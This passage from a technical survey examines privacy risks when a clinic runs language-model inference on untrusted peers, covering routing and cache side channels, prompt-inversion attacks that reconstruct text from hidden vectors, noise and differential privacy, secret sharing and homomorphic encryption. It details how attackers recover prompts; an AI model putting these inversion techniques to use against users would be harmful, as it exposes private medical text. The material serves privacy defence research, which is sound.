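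The running time could still reveal the router's choice. In Zhang, Zheng and Lou's measurements, the smallest model took 4 seconds and sent 1.9 GB, the middle one took 70 seconds and sent 58.5 GB, and the largest took 200 seconds and sent 156 GB. A server that recorded when a request finished could tell them apart. Padding every request to match the largest model's time and traffic would close this leak, but it would also remove the speed-up of up to 1.95 times that the system gains by using smaller models on easy inputs. The choice among three models reveals little about a text beyond the router's estimate of its difficulty. It would reveal more in a system like Gensyn's, where a router chooses between models for different subjects.

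### Noisy requests and renumbered experts

Some defences hide routing information from an outsider but not from the peer that does the work. Touheed (2026), in *SS-ZKR*, proposes a way for AI agents in different organisations to send requests through an intermediary that can't read them. The sender turns the purpose of the request into an intent vector *v*, adds random noise *η*, and restores the length to 1:

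*ṽ* = (*v* + *η*) / ‖*v* + *η*‖

The intermediary compares *ṽ* with a list of vectors describing what each agent can do, and forwards the encrypted request to the best match. A cryptographic proof shows that *ṽ* belongs to the request without revealing the request. More noise hides the request's purpose better but makes the request more likely to go to the wrong agent.

The intermediary still learns the destination and a broad category such as "financial reporting", and the receiving agent decrypts the request. Touheed also does not address leaks through timing, message size and frequency, or cooperation between the intermediary and a malicious agent. Touheed analyzes the design's overhead but reports no experimental results. The design would do little for the clinic, which already runs the router and needs to hide its routing choices from the receiving peers.

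Nuriyev and Kulp suggest renumbering the experts from time to time, so that a decoder trained on the old numbers stops working. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that reordering the experts together with the matching rows of the router leaves the model's output unchanged. But a peer can recognise an expert by its weights under any number. Renumbering would only confuse someone who watches the traffic without access to the weights, and that person could still learn which machine holds which experts by counting how often each is busy.

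### Access patterns inside a machine

Someone other than the peer's operator may also be able to see the routing choices. *MoEcho* (2025) describes an attack by a program that shares a graphics card with the model. The card's performance counters reveal how many tokens each expert processed, and delays in a shared memory cache reveal the order in which the experts ran. The cache method misidentified experts in 3.4 percent of cases because some experts shared a block of memory.

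Encrypting memory doesn't prevent this kind of attack if the program reads different parts of it for different inputs. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model that ran inside an encrypted virtual machine and skipped the weights of inactive neurons to save time. They reconstructed prompts and answers almost perfectly by watching which blocks of memory the program used for just 100 neurons. In general, a program can hide its access pattern only by making it the same for every input or by randomising it so that it doesn't depend on the input. Both require extra work, which reduces the savings that are the main reason to use a mixture of experts.

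## Choosing the split point and adding noise

Hiding the routing does little to protect the clinic if the peers can read the vectors. The clinic might make them harder to read by running the first layers on its own machine, so that peers receive vectors from deeper in the model, and by adding random noise to whatever it sends.

Splitting the model at a later layer weakens some attacks, but not the token-by-token matching attack, which recovered nearly every prompt at both the first and the 26th layer. The argument for a later split is that early layers deal mostly with individual words, while later ones represent more abstract information that the model needs for its answer. A peer that started in the middle of the model would learn less if the vector it received encoded "chronic illness, needs follow-up" but no longer encoded the wording.

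### Attacks on deeper layers

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover prompts from the vectors at layers throughout the 32-layer Llama-2 7B. Like Qu and colleagues' attacker, theirs has the model's weights and adjusts estimated embeddings until they produce the received vectors. The attacker then looks up the nearest token for each embedding.

The simplest form of this method becomes unstable at deeper layers. The gradients the attacker uses to adjust the embeddings reached about 10<sup>12</sup> at the eighth layer. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote each embedding as a weighted mixture of a few thousand fixed directions taken from the embedding table, and limited the size of the weights. The table shows the results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct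 with the share of original tokens recovered.

| Layer | Method | F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Mixture | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Mixture | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Mixture | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Mixture | 56.0 | 4.0% |

The attack recovers less from deeper layers, but a clinic that ran half the model itself would still expose nearly a third of short prompts word for word. Longer prompts were no safer. From the middle layer of Llama-3 8B, the attack recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation with an F1 score of 86.9. Using a larger model didn't help either. With the same settings, the attack scored 78.5 on long mental-health prompts against the 8-billion-parameter model and 88.3 against a 70-billion-parameter one, although the larger model took seven times as long to attack.

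Dong and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacks the model's weights but can run text through the model and see the vectors. This attacker trained a translation model on about 9,500 general prompts and their vectors. Against the 70-billion-parameter model, the attack scored 90.8 on mental-health prompts and 60.4 on programming tasks, which differed more from the training text.

Fan and Wang (2026) found in *What Does the Server See?* that an even simpler attack works when the client keeps only the first five layers. Their method, ActInv, adjusts all the embeddings together for 2,000 steps, then looks up the nearest tokens. It doesn't use a second language model, a penalty or a special set of directions. On general questions and patients' messages to doctors, ActInv recovered more than 98 percent of the tokens for six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and 92 to 99 percent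 for four Falcon3 models. Attacking an average general question on Qwen3-8B took 7.2 minutes with one consumer graphics card.

To test how depth affects ActInv, Fan and Wang set half the numbers in each vector to zero before sending it, because the attack otherwise succeeded too often to show much difference between depths. For the patients' messages on the smallest Qwen3 model, recovery fell from 99.6 percent of tokens with two local layers to 75.8 percent with seven. They suggest that each layer loses some information and also makes the attacker's search harder. The second explanation fits the other evidence better, because the matching attack recovered complete prompts at the 26th layer, which would be impossible if the earlier layers had erased the wording.

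In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tested a classifier like the one Luo and colleagues used in their Petals attack. On medical text in Llama-2 7B, it recovered 84.7 percent of tokens after four layers, 80.7 percent after eight, 80.2 percent after 12 and 81.1 percent after 16. Running 16 layers instead of four would therefore require much more computation from the clinic but hide less than another 4 percent of the tokens from this attacker.

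### Why the words remain

Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the original embedding stays in the sum. A layer can obscure the embedding only by adding a large vector that points in a similar or opposite direction.

Ye, Luo and colleagues found in *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* (2026) that the early layers add mostly in directions other than those that distinguish the embeddings. For example, if the embeddings differ only in their first two numbers and "insulin" is (2, 6, 0), a layer that adds (0, 0, 9) makes the vector much longer, but "insulin" can still be identified from the first two numbers. Real layers don't separate the directions this neatly, but the effect is similar.

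Ye and colleagues demonstrated this on Llama-3 8B by treating each hidden vector as an embedding and looking up the token whose embedding had the closest direction. For a two-sentence description of Apple, this lookup gave a Rouge-L overlap of 0.96 after five layers and 0.88 after ten. The attacker needed only the public embedding table, not the weights of those layers. After 25 layers, the overlap fell to 0.23, but an attacker who had the weights and adjusted the embeddings still reached 0.84.

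### Measuring a layer's resistance

Fan and Wang looked for a way to predict which layers resist inversion. An attacker's reconstruction rarely matches the received vector exactly, and working backwards through a layer can enlarge or shrink the error. For example, an error of 0.01 in a layer's output corresponds to an error of 0.02 in its input if the layer halves every number, or 0.005 if it doubles every number.

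For small errors, the relationship is approximately

*δ* ≈ Δ*J*

where *δ* is the error in the output, Δ the matching error in the input and *J* the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The perturbation amplification factor is meant to measure how large Δ is for a random *δ*. A high factor means that a slight mismatch leaves the attacker very uncertain about the input.

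The measured factors varied widely, ranging from 0.116 to 5.281 within Falcon3-1B. The first normalisation step had a factor of 7.501 in Qwen3-0.6B but 0.328 in Falcon3-1B. Activation functions had low factors in all four models tested, although designers often assumed these non-linear steps made inversion hard.

Even a high factor doesn't make a layer safe, because it can only amplify an existing error. If the attacker has the exact vectors and tries the right token, the only mismatch is rounding error. A factor of 5 would turn a rounding error of 0.0001 into 0.0005, which is far too small to make the attacker mistake one token for another.

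The measure itself is also doubtful. Fan and Wang checked it by removing one layer at a time and repeating the attack. If layers with high factors protect the input, removing them should make recovery easier, so the factor should correlate positively with the attack's success. The reported correlations were instead between −0.59 and −0.81. The published formula also fails for a layer that multiplies a single number by 0.1, giving about 0.1 when the true amplification is 10. The clinic shouldn't choose a split point from these factors without running real attacks at that layer.

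### Keeping the last layers too

Moving the split point deeper protects only the input side. Whoever runs the output layer can read the answer, and withholding that layer isn't enough if a public version exists. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers approximated private answers by feeding the server's last vectors into the final part of a pre-trained model. It also notes that most defences protect the first layers and do little against this attack.

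*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system that runs both ends of the model on the user's machine. For the 32-layer Mistral 7B, that machine runs the embedding step, the first two layers, the last two layers and the output layer, which take 2 GB of graphics memory. A rented server runs the 28 layers in between.

Every new token requires a round trip to the server. To reduce the number of trips, the software guesses several tokens ahead, sends the guesses together, and uses the results to check which ones the model would have chosen. On average, it accepted 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip. With a round trip of about 80 milliseconds, the system produced 8.7 to 9.3 tokens per second for Mistral 7B and 7.8 to 8.7 for a model with 12 billion parameters.

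The same local graphics card could run all of Mistral 7B at about 39 tokens per second, so splitting a model of this size makes no sense. Splitting is useful for much larger models, but their layers are also larger. BLOOM has 70 layers of about 2.5 billion parameters each. Keeping four layers at each end locally would take about 39 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, in addition to the embedding table.

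Cunningham trained a small classifier to recover tokens from the vectors the server receives. It identified 58.8 percent of tokens when the first two layers ran locally, 44.3 percent with four, 44.8 percent with six and 34.8 percent with eight. Results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs because the test set had only 221 examples.

Depth seems to help much more here than in the tests by Noorbakhsh and colleagues, but the attacker's lack of data probably explains much of the difference. The classifier was trained on about 880 examples, which covered at most 880 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so it could hardly recognise the rest. Cunningham describes the results as a lower bound on the risk and expects the attack to work better with a larger training set.

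The design also assumes that the server lacks the weights of the local layers. For an open-weight model, the user would have to train those layers further to meet this assumption, but privately training layers and adapters gave little protection in earlier experiments.

Even when the clinic runs both the first and final layers, the peer receives each token of the answer as a new input vector. Keeping the final layers local therefore protects the answer only if the input vectors are also secure.

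### Differential privacy

Random noise is the other measure, and differential privacy is the usual way to state how much protection it gives. A random procedure *M* satisfies *ε*-differential privacy if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* that it should make hard to tell apart, and any set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*]

A small *ε* means the output would be almost as likely if the input had been different, so the output reveals little about which input the clinic used. Local differential privacy, the strictest version, requires this for every pair of possible inputs.

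Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the patient has diabetes. If *ε* is 1 for the whole note, the odds can rise by at most a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, which takes the probability to about 23 percent. If *ε* is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability could rise to 99.96 percent. The *ε* values for separate tokens add up, so protecting each of 50 tokens with an *ε* of 1 guarantees only an *ε* of 50 for the whole note.

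One standard method adds noise from the Laplace distribution. The scale of the noise has to be *s*/*ε*, where *s* is the largest total change that replacing one input with another could cause. If the clinic sent one number between −1 and 1, *s* would be 2. For a vector of 4,096 such numbers, *s* could be as much as 8,192, so an *ε* of 1 would require noise thousands of times larger than the numbers. To reduce the scale to 0.1, the clinic would have to accept an *ε* of 81,920.

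Designers often choose an *ε* too large to give meaningful protection. Dong and colleagues added Laplace noise to the middle layer of Llama-3 8B with an *ε* of 5,000. The model's accuracy fell slightly, and their translation attack worked as well as before. At that *ε*, the formal guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor with more than 2,000 digits. Their attack that adjusts embeddings failed at every noise level tested, so a test using only that attack would have made the defence appear to work.

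Strong noise can protect a prompt. In *SpliTEE* (2026), which combines noise with enclaves, an attacker who knew how the system generated the noise recovered only 20.7 percent of the prompt's tokens, hardly more than an attacker who didn't know. Some of those matches were probably common words. The test used an *ε* much larger than 1, the value *SpliTEE* considers safe. The clinic's difficulty is getting that protection with an ordinary model and still receiving a useful answer.

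### Why noise damages the answer first

An attacker with the weights only has to decide which token best fits the noisy vector. Suppose the vectors for two tokens are 1 unit apart, and the clinic adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a vector's 4,096 numbers. The total length of the noise is about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 units, much more than the distance between the two vectors.

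But most of this noise points in directions that don't affect which token the attacker picks. The attacker picks the wrong token only if the noise along the line between the two tokens exceeds 0.5 units. The standard deviation along any one line is still 0.1, so this is a five-sigma event, with a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Even if all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were this close to the right one, the attacker would pick wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

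The model doesn't compare the vector with a list of tokens first, so all 6.4 units of noise go into its calculations. Token embeddings are also far apart. When Ye and colleagues mixed the embeddings of up to eight random tokens in random proportions, the token in the whole vocabulary nearest to the mixture was almost always one of those they had mixed.

Experiments on several models found the same imbalance.

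- Thomas and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B. Its score on a broad benchmark fell to 5.8 percent of normal, but the recovered text still had a Rouge-L overlap of 0.91 with the original. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which also disturbs the vectors, reduced the overlap only to 0.88.
- Dong and colleagues found that embedding noise of 0.01 cut Llama-3 8B's accuracy on MMLU to below 40 percent and barely affected their attack. Noise of 0.05 stopped the attack but reduced the model to guessing. Gemma tolerated noise of 0.01 without harm, probably because its embeddings are on a different scale, so the clinic can't copy a noise level from one model to another.
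- Ye and colleagues tried embedding noise that gave almost no protection. Llama-3 8B's accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 77.8 to 2.0 percent, and it failed every programming task.
- In the strongest noise test by Fan and Wang, answers from Falcon3-1B to the patients' messages scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.28 under very weak noise. ActInv still recovered 68 percent of the tokens.

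Split-and-Denoise, a 2024 system, was designed to protect embeddings with noise while limiting the damage to the model's output. The client adds noise to the embeddings before sending them, then uses its knowledge of that noise to reduce its effect on what the server returns. Noorbakhsh and colleagues group it with ordinary noise, which either protects too little or ruins the model's output.

### Choosing what to remove

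Random noise mostly goes in unhelpful directions, so the clinic might do better to choose the changes deliberately. Fan and Wang developed PriPert to do this. The client uses the gradients of its own layers to estimate which numbers in a vector to keep and which to set to zero, so that an attacker who works backwards from the altered vector ends up far from the original embeddings.

With half the numbers set to zero, ActInv recovered 44 percent of the tokens in patients' messages on Qwen3-30B, compared with 97 percent when the client simply removed the smallest numbers. GPT-4o rated the accuracy of the answers at 2.68 out of 4. With only a tenth of the numbers removed, the rating was 3.34, but the attacker recovered 90 percent of the tokens. The calculation takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens, while ordinary noise takes 1 second.

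PriPert also reduced the success of three earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B. The scores, which average two measures of token recovery, were 1.9 for Luo and colleagues' classifier, 44.9 for Dong and colleagues' method and 46.1 for Qu and colleagues' method.

None of these attacks searches the full vocabulary one token at a time, and that search could be much more dangerous. PriPert leaves the numbers it doesn't set to zero unchanged, so an attacker with the weights could run each candidate token through the first layers and compare only the nonzero positions, where the right token would match almost exactly. A vector of 4,096 numbers would leave 2,048 for the comparison, far more than needed to tell 150,000 tokens apart. Fan and Wang's proof of a minimum reconstruction error assumes an attacker who tries to reproduce the altered vector, including its zeros.

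The random scaling method of Ye and colleagues may have a similar weakness. The client runs ten layers and shrinks each token's vector by a random factor after each of the first nine, so that the layers' own additions make up more of the result. This reduced the Rouge-L overlap to 0.44 on Llama-3 8B, while accuracy on mathematical word problems fell only from 77.8 to 72.6 percent. But each token has only nine secret factors, and an attacker who receives its 4,096 numbers could estimate those factors for each candidate token and check whether the result fits. Ye and colleagues also set a low standard of protection, an overlap below 0.5. A recovered text just above that level still contained "Indianapolis" and most of a sentence about a museum's move.

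Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead train small networks, called adapters, to discard information. After each of the first four layers, an adapter compresses every vector from 4,096 numbers to 256 and expands it again. They train a second network at the same time to identify the tokens, and the adapters learn to make it fail while preserving the model's predictions.

The adapters replace the original vector instead of adding to it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that adding a fixed function of the vector removes no information if different vectors still give different results, which is always true when the added part changes more slowly than the vector. Additive adapters reduced the success of the network they trained against to about 50 percent. But a new attacker, trained from scratch on the protected vectors, recovered more than 85 percent, so a defence can appear to work only because it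 was trained to defeat one particular attacker.

The table compares the full method with ordinary noise on Llama-2 7B, with a newly trained classifier as the attacker. Each cell gives the percentage of tokens the attacker recovered, then the model's perplexity (lower is better).

| Defence | Medical | Legal | Airline reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 17.3 | 94.7 / 10.0 | 88.4 / 32.9 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 68.7 / 21.4 | 89.4 / 12.3 | 76.4 / 46.0 |
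| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 26.7 / 4,222 | 56.2 / 903 | 17.2 / 2,537 |
| Laplace noise, 0.1 | 61.1 / 31.5 | 85.8 / 17.4 | 64.9 / 75.2 |
| Adapters | 53.7 / 60.1 | 53.8 / 11.9 | 63.4 / 90.1 |

The adapter figures come from separate runs with slightly different baselines, so small differences mean little. For legal text, the adapters were clearly better than noise. For airline reviews, they were hardly better than Laplace noise, and for medical text they hid somewhat more but with nearly twice the perplexity. The paper's own comparison makes the adapters look stronger because it lists recovery rates of about 51 percent that match those of the network used in training. Against Qu and colleagues' attack, the adapters reduced recovery to between 46 and 48 percent. They added 5.6 to 8.4 percent to the running time.

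Compressing each token to 256 numbers guarantees very little protection by itself. At 8 bits per number, those numbers can hold 2,048 bits, and identifying one of 32,000 tokens takes only 15. The protection depends on what the adapters happened to learn, so a better attacker could recover more.

### Sending the same input twice

Noise also wears off if the clinic sends the same input repeatedly. Suppose a peer receives *n* copies of a vector *h*, each with fresh and independent noise of standard deviation *σ*. The average of the copies is

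*h* + (*η*<sub>1</sub> + *η*<sub>2</sub> + … + *η*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*

where *η*<sub>*i*</sub> is the noise in copy *i*. The variances of independent noise add up, so the sum has variance *nσ*². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *σ*²/*n*. The standard deviation of the averaged noise is therefore

*σ*/√*n*

Averaging 100 copies of the same vector, each with independent noise, reduces the noise to a tenth of its original level. Averaging 25 copies reduces noise of 0.5 to 0.1. In the table above, that reduction roughly corresponds to an attacker recovering 69 percent of the medical tokens instead of 27 percent, although averaging would be less exact there because Noorbakhsh and colleagues added noise at several layers. In differential privacy terms, 100 copies with an *ε* of 1 each guarantee only an *ε* of 100 in total.

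The clinic could easily send this many copies without noticing. Its software might retry after a lost connection or send the whole history to a replacement peer. If every letter opens with the same 20-token heading, a peer that receives vectors for 100 letters gets 100 noisy copies of the heading's vectors. That may be enough to reveal a doctor's name or the department. An attacker who controls several peers can pool their copies.

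To prevent averaging, the clinic could generate the noise for each token from a secret key and all the text up to that point. The same heading would then always get the same noise, and the peer would learn nothing new about its wording from further copies. But the peer could recognise the repeated vectors and learn that two letters began the same way.

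## Computing on encrypted or secret-shared vectors

Noise strong enough to hide the clinic's note also spoils the answer. Cryptographic methods avoid this trade-off by having the peers calculate with numbers that look random to them. The clinic then converts their results into almost exactly the answer that the original vectors would have given. These methods take longer, use more network traffic, or both.

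### Encryption and obfuscation

Encryption in transit, such as TLS, protects data while it crosses a network, and encryption at rest protects data on a disk. Both protections end when a computer decrypts the data to work with it. With encryption during computation, the peer works on the data without ever decrypting it, so its operator cannot read the data in memory.

Unlike obfuscation, these methods have a security proof that rests on a stated assumption. A hardness assumption is that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem in a feasible time, and the proof shows that anyone who could read the data could also solve that problem. A non-collusion assumption is that certain parties won't combine what they hold. The security case for shuffled vectors rested only on the huge number of possible permutations and a flawed statistical argument.

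Products described as using "encryption" can offer different kinds of protection. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025) proposes Equivariant Encryption, which transforms a model's internal representations so that the model can run on them with almost no slowdown. Secret rotations and permutations also fit that description. Before relying on any such scheme, the clinic should ask which hard problem an attacker would have to solve to break it.

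### Splitting a number into shares

Secret sharing splits a number into parts that individually reveal nothing about it. Suppose all calculations are modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. To share the number 7 between two servers, the clinic picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 45, and gives it to the first server. The second server gets 63, because 45 + 63 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7.

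The first server's share, 45, reveals nothing about the secret. The secret would be 8 if the other share were 64 and 9 if it were 65. All 101 possibilities are equally likely, so more computing power wouldn't help the server find the secret.

The servers can still calculate. To multiply the secret by 3, each multiplies its own share:

- 3 × 45 = 135, which leaves 34.
- 3 × 63 = 189, which leaves 88.

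The clinic adds the results and gets 34 + 88 = 122, which leaves 21, the right answer. Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix uses only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so two peers with the same open-weight model can do it on shares without exchanging messages. The clinic must first scale the fractions in its vectors up to whole numbers.

Each share of a 4,096-number vector also has 4,096 numbers, so both peers do the full amount of work and both need the weights. If the clinic kept one share itself and used only one peer, it would do as much matrix multiplication as if it ran the layer alone.

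### Why non-linear steps need interaction

Squaring doesn't work this way. The first server gets 45² = 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the second gets 63² = 3,969, which leaves 30. The sum is 35, but 7² is 49. The missing 14 is the remainder of 2 × 45 × 63, which neither server can calculate without the other's share.

The servers can solve this by exchanging masked values.

1. Before the note arrives, the clinic picks a random mask, say 20, and computes its square, 400, which leaves 97. It splits the mask into 50 and 71, and the square into 10 and 87.
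2. Each server subtracts its share of the mask from its share of the secret, which gives 45 − 50 = −5 and 63 − 71 = −8. They exchange these results and both learn that the secret minus the mask is −13. This reveals nothing about the secret, because the mask is random and they use it only once.
3. The secret is the mask minus 13, so its square is mask² − 26 × mask + 169. The first server computes 10 − 26 × 50 + 169, which leaves 91. The second computes 87 − 26 × 71, which leaves 59.
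4. The shares add up to 91 + 59 = 150, which leaves 49.

Beaver triples, a standard technique, do the same for the product of two different secrets. Attention needs such products because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the note.

Steps that involve comparisons take more exchanges. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes two methods common in secure multi-party computation. The first converts the shares of a number into shares of its separate bits, and the servers exchange messages as they process the bit shares. The second, function secret sharing, moves most of the communication into a preparation phase, in which a dealer gives the servers large, single-use keys for each non-linear step.

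### Why home connections are a poor fit

Huang and colleagues estimated how long these methods would take to run BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters, on 128 tokens. They ran both parties on one machine, then calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages. The table gives times in seconds.

| Method | Local network, 1 GB/s | Internet, 70 MB/s | Internet, 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
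| Shares of bits, after preparation | 8.2 | 232 | 182 |
| Function secret sharing, keys ready | 2.3 | 47 | 33 |
| Function secret sharing, including keys | 24 | 301 | 38 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The internet columns assume a round trip of 70 milliseconds. In the first row, raising the bandwidth about 700-fold reduced the time only from 232 to 182 seconds, because the servers spend most of that time waiting for each other. The remaining delay corresponds to about 2,500 consecutive round trips, and more bandwidth doesn't shorten the distance they cover. A model that generates text repeats the whole process for every token.

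The main difficulty with function secret sharing is the keys, which take up about 17 GB for one run of BERT-Base. If the clinic generated them itself and uploaded them over a home-style connection at 20 megabits per second, sending one server's keys could take nearly two hours, and the next note would need new ones.

Researchers often assume much better connections than volunteers have. The tests in *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system, model a wide-area network with a delay of 4 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 400 MB/s. That bandwidth is 160 times the clinic's upload speed, and Cunningham measured round trips of 78 to 85 milliseconds over the public internet. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) reports that even without cryptography, communication took up 17.8 percent of inference time in one test of a 30-billion-parameter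 model and 56.6 percent in another.

Home computers also disconnect. If one of two servers goes offline, its share goes with it, and the other can't finish the calculation.

Multi-party protocols can run language models of a useful size. "PUMA: Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes", cited in *FESC* (2026), is one example. Batching increases throughput because one round trip can serve many inputs. On the fastest internet connection they tested, Huang and colleagues processed BERT-Base inputs 51 times as fast in batches of 128 as one at a time. A clinic could use batching to summarise a day's notes overnight, but not to get one summary quickly.

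The clinic's expert-based design could avoid most of the exchanges if the clinic did the non-linear steps itself. It would split each vector into two shares, send one to each of two peers that hold the same expert, add the results they return, apply the non-linear function, and split the result again for the expert's next weight matrix. The peers would never need to contact each other or use prepared masks. As with Belikov and Fedotov's mixing method, each token would take at least 64 round trips, or about 5 seconds. Splitting the vectors this way would also double the peers' work and still reveal which experts the router picked. These figures are calculated, not measured in a test of such a system.

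### When share-holders cooperate

If the two peers add their shares, they recover the original vectors, and the attacks on unprotected vectors work as before. The clinic would see no sign of this. The peers could also keep their shares and combine them years later, or an intruder could copy both sets, much as one attacker in the Dragos test held secrets from two providers.

Using more peers can make the secret harder to recover. In Shamir secret sharing, the secret is the height at which a random curve crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one other point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, any two points are enough to find the secret. If it is a polynomial of degree *d*, finding the secret takes *d* + 1 points, and *d* points reveal nothing about it.

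Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, reduce the traffic by storing *k* secrets in one curve. Their protocol requires at least 2*d* + 1 parties and tolerates *d* − *k* + 1 colluders. With 11 parties and *d* = 5, storing three secrets per curve instead of one reduces the number of colluders it can tolerate from five to three. They tested the protocol on image classifiers and assumed that all parties follow it.

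If the clinic picks peers at random, the chance that an attacker can recover the secret depends on the attacker's share of the swarm.

| Attacker's share of the peers | Holds both of 2 | Holds at least 6 of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

Using eleven peers is safer than using two against an attacker who controls few peers, but less safe against one who has filled half the swarm with false identities. If the clinic picks a new pair of peers for each note, even a 1 percent risk per note grows to 63 percent over 100 notes.

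Non-collusion is more believable between two organisations the clinic can name than between anonymous peers. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about their fastest results, since two servers on the same local network probably have the same owner.

### Computing on ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The client encrypts its input and sends the ciphertext, the server computes on it, and the client decrypts the result. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any number of additions and multiplications.

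A toy version for single digits shows how this is possible. The clinic's secret key is 2,003. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 2,003:

- 3 + 40 + 57 × 2,003 = 114,214
- 2 + 30 + 81 × 2,003 = 162,275

To decrypt, the clinic divides by 2,003 and keeps the last digit of the remainder. The server can add the ciphertexts to get 276,489, which has remainder 75, so the clinic reads 5. The server can also multiply them to get 18,534,076,850, which has remainder 1,376, so the clinic reads 6.

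The multiples of 10 are noise. Without them, every encrypted zero would be an exact multiple of the key, and anyone with a few of these could find the key as their common factor. But the noise grows with each calculation, from 40 and 30 to 70 in the sum and 1,370 in the product. If the server multiplies the product by the encrypted 2 again, the digit and noise together come to 44,032, far more than the key. Dividing by the key then leaves a remainder of 1,969, so the clinic reads 9 instead of 2, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

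Real systems need far larger keys. Most systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. Its results are approximate because the noise also affects the last digits of each number. Its security depends on the difficulty of the ring learning with errors problem, which is to recover a secret from equations that each contain a small random error. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve these equations, although ordinary algebra would solve them easily if they had no errors.

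*Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) explains that the server doesn't get "even a single bit of information" about the data unless someone breaks the cryptography. About 4,096 known pairs expose a secret rotation, but an attacker who knows what many ciphertexts contain still can't read the next one. Encrypting the same heading twice gives two ciphertexts that the server can't match.

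The server refreshes a ciphertext after a certain number of multiplications to keep the noise under control. This step, called bootstrapping, in effect decrypts the ciphertext inside another layer of encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, so the server never sees the data. Bootstrapping is slow and often takes up most of the running time.

### Replacing softmax with a polynomial

CKKS can only add and multiply, but softmax needs exponentials and division, and normalisation needs a square root, so the server approximates these functions with polynomials. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is close to *e*<sup>*x*</sup> when *x* is small. At *x* = 0.5 it gives 1.625, and the true value is about 1.649. At *x* = 3 it gives 8.5 instead of 20.1. A polynomial that stays accurate over a wider range needs a higher degree, which means more multiplications and more refreshing.

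*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system that chooses each polynomial's range from measurements on sample text. A few numbers in a model's hidden vectors are often much larger than the rest and would widen these ranges. To prevent this, Themis uses a version of the model whose vectors have been rotated to spread large values over many positions. The rotation is public and adds no secrecy.

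Perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short passages when the model used polynomials without encryption. Fan and colleagues did not report perplexity for the encrypted model, although that model predicted the expected next token in three repeated runs. The ranges for the polynomials came from general text. A medical note with unusual abbreviations could produce values outside those ranges, where the polynomials could be badly wrong.

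### What encrypted language models cost

*EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) used graphics processors to speed up GPT-2 on encrypted data. Researchers have since moved on to models with 8 billion parameters. *Cachemir* (2026) stores the attention keys and values in encrypted form so that the server doesn't have to recompute them for each token, and *ROSETTA* (2026) combines two encryption schemes to run a further 1.4 to 2 times faster. On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0 as a public demonstration. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) presents it as the first language model to run entirely on encrypted data.

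In most of these systems, the client has to help with every token. It decrypts the model's output, picks the token and sends it back encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) introduces AR-HE, which lets the server pick the token without decrypting it.

| System | Model | Hardware | Work timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis (Fan and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | One pass through a 128-token prompt | 366 s |
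| *Cachemir* | Llama 3 8B | Graphics processor | One new token | 97 s |
| *ROSETTA* | Three models, up to Llama 3 8B | Graphics processor | One new token | 78–408 s |
| AR-HE (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small | One H100 | One new token, picked under encryption | 544 s |
| Bel-0 (De Poorter) | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | One new token | 0.5–0.6 s |

The rows measure different work on different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. AR-HE also needs 4,630 seconds to process the prompt before it produces its first token.

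Encrypting only the private part of the prompt reduces the computation needed. Fan and colleagues cite a system that processed 4,096 tokens with Llama 2 7B in 85 seconds on eight consumer graphics cards, but encrypted only the last 128 tokens. The clinic could likewise leave its standard instructions readable and encrypt only the note.

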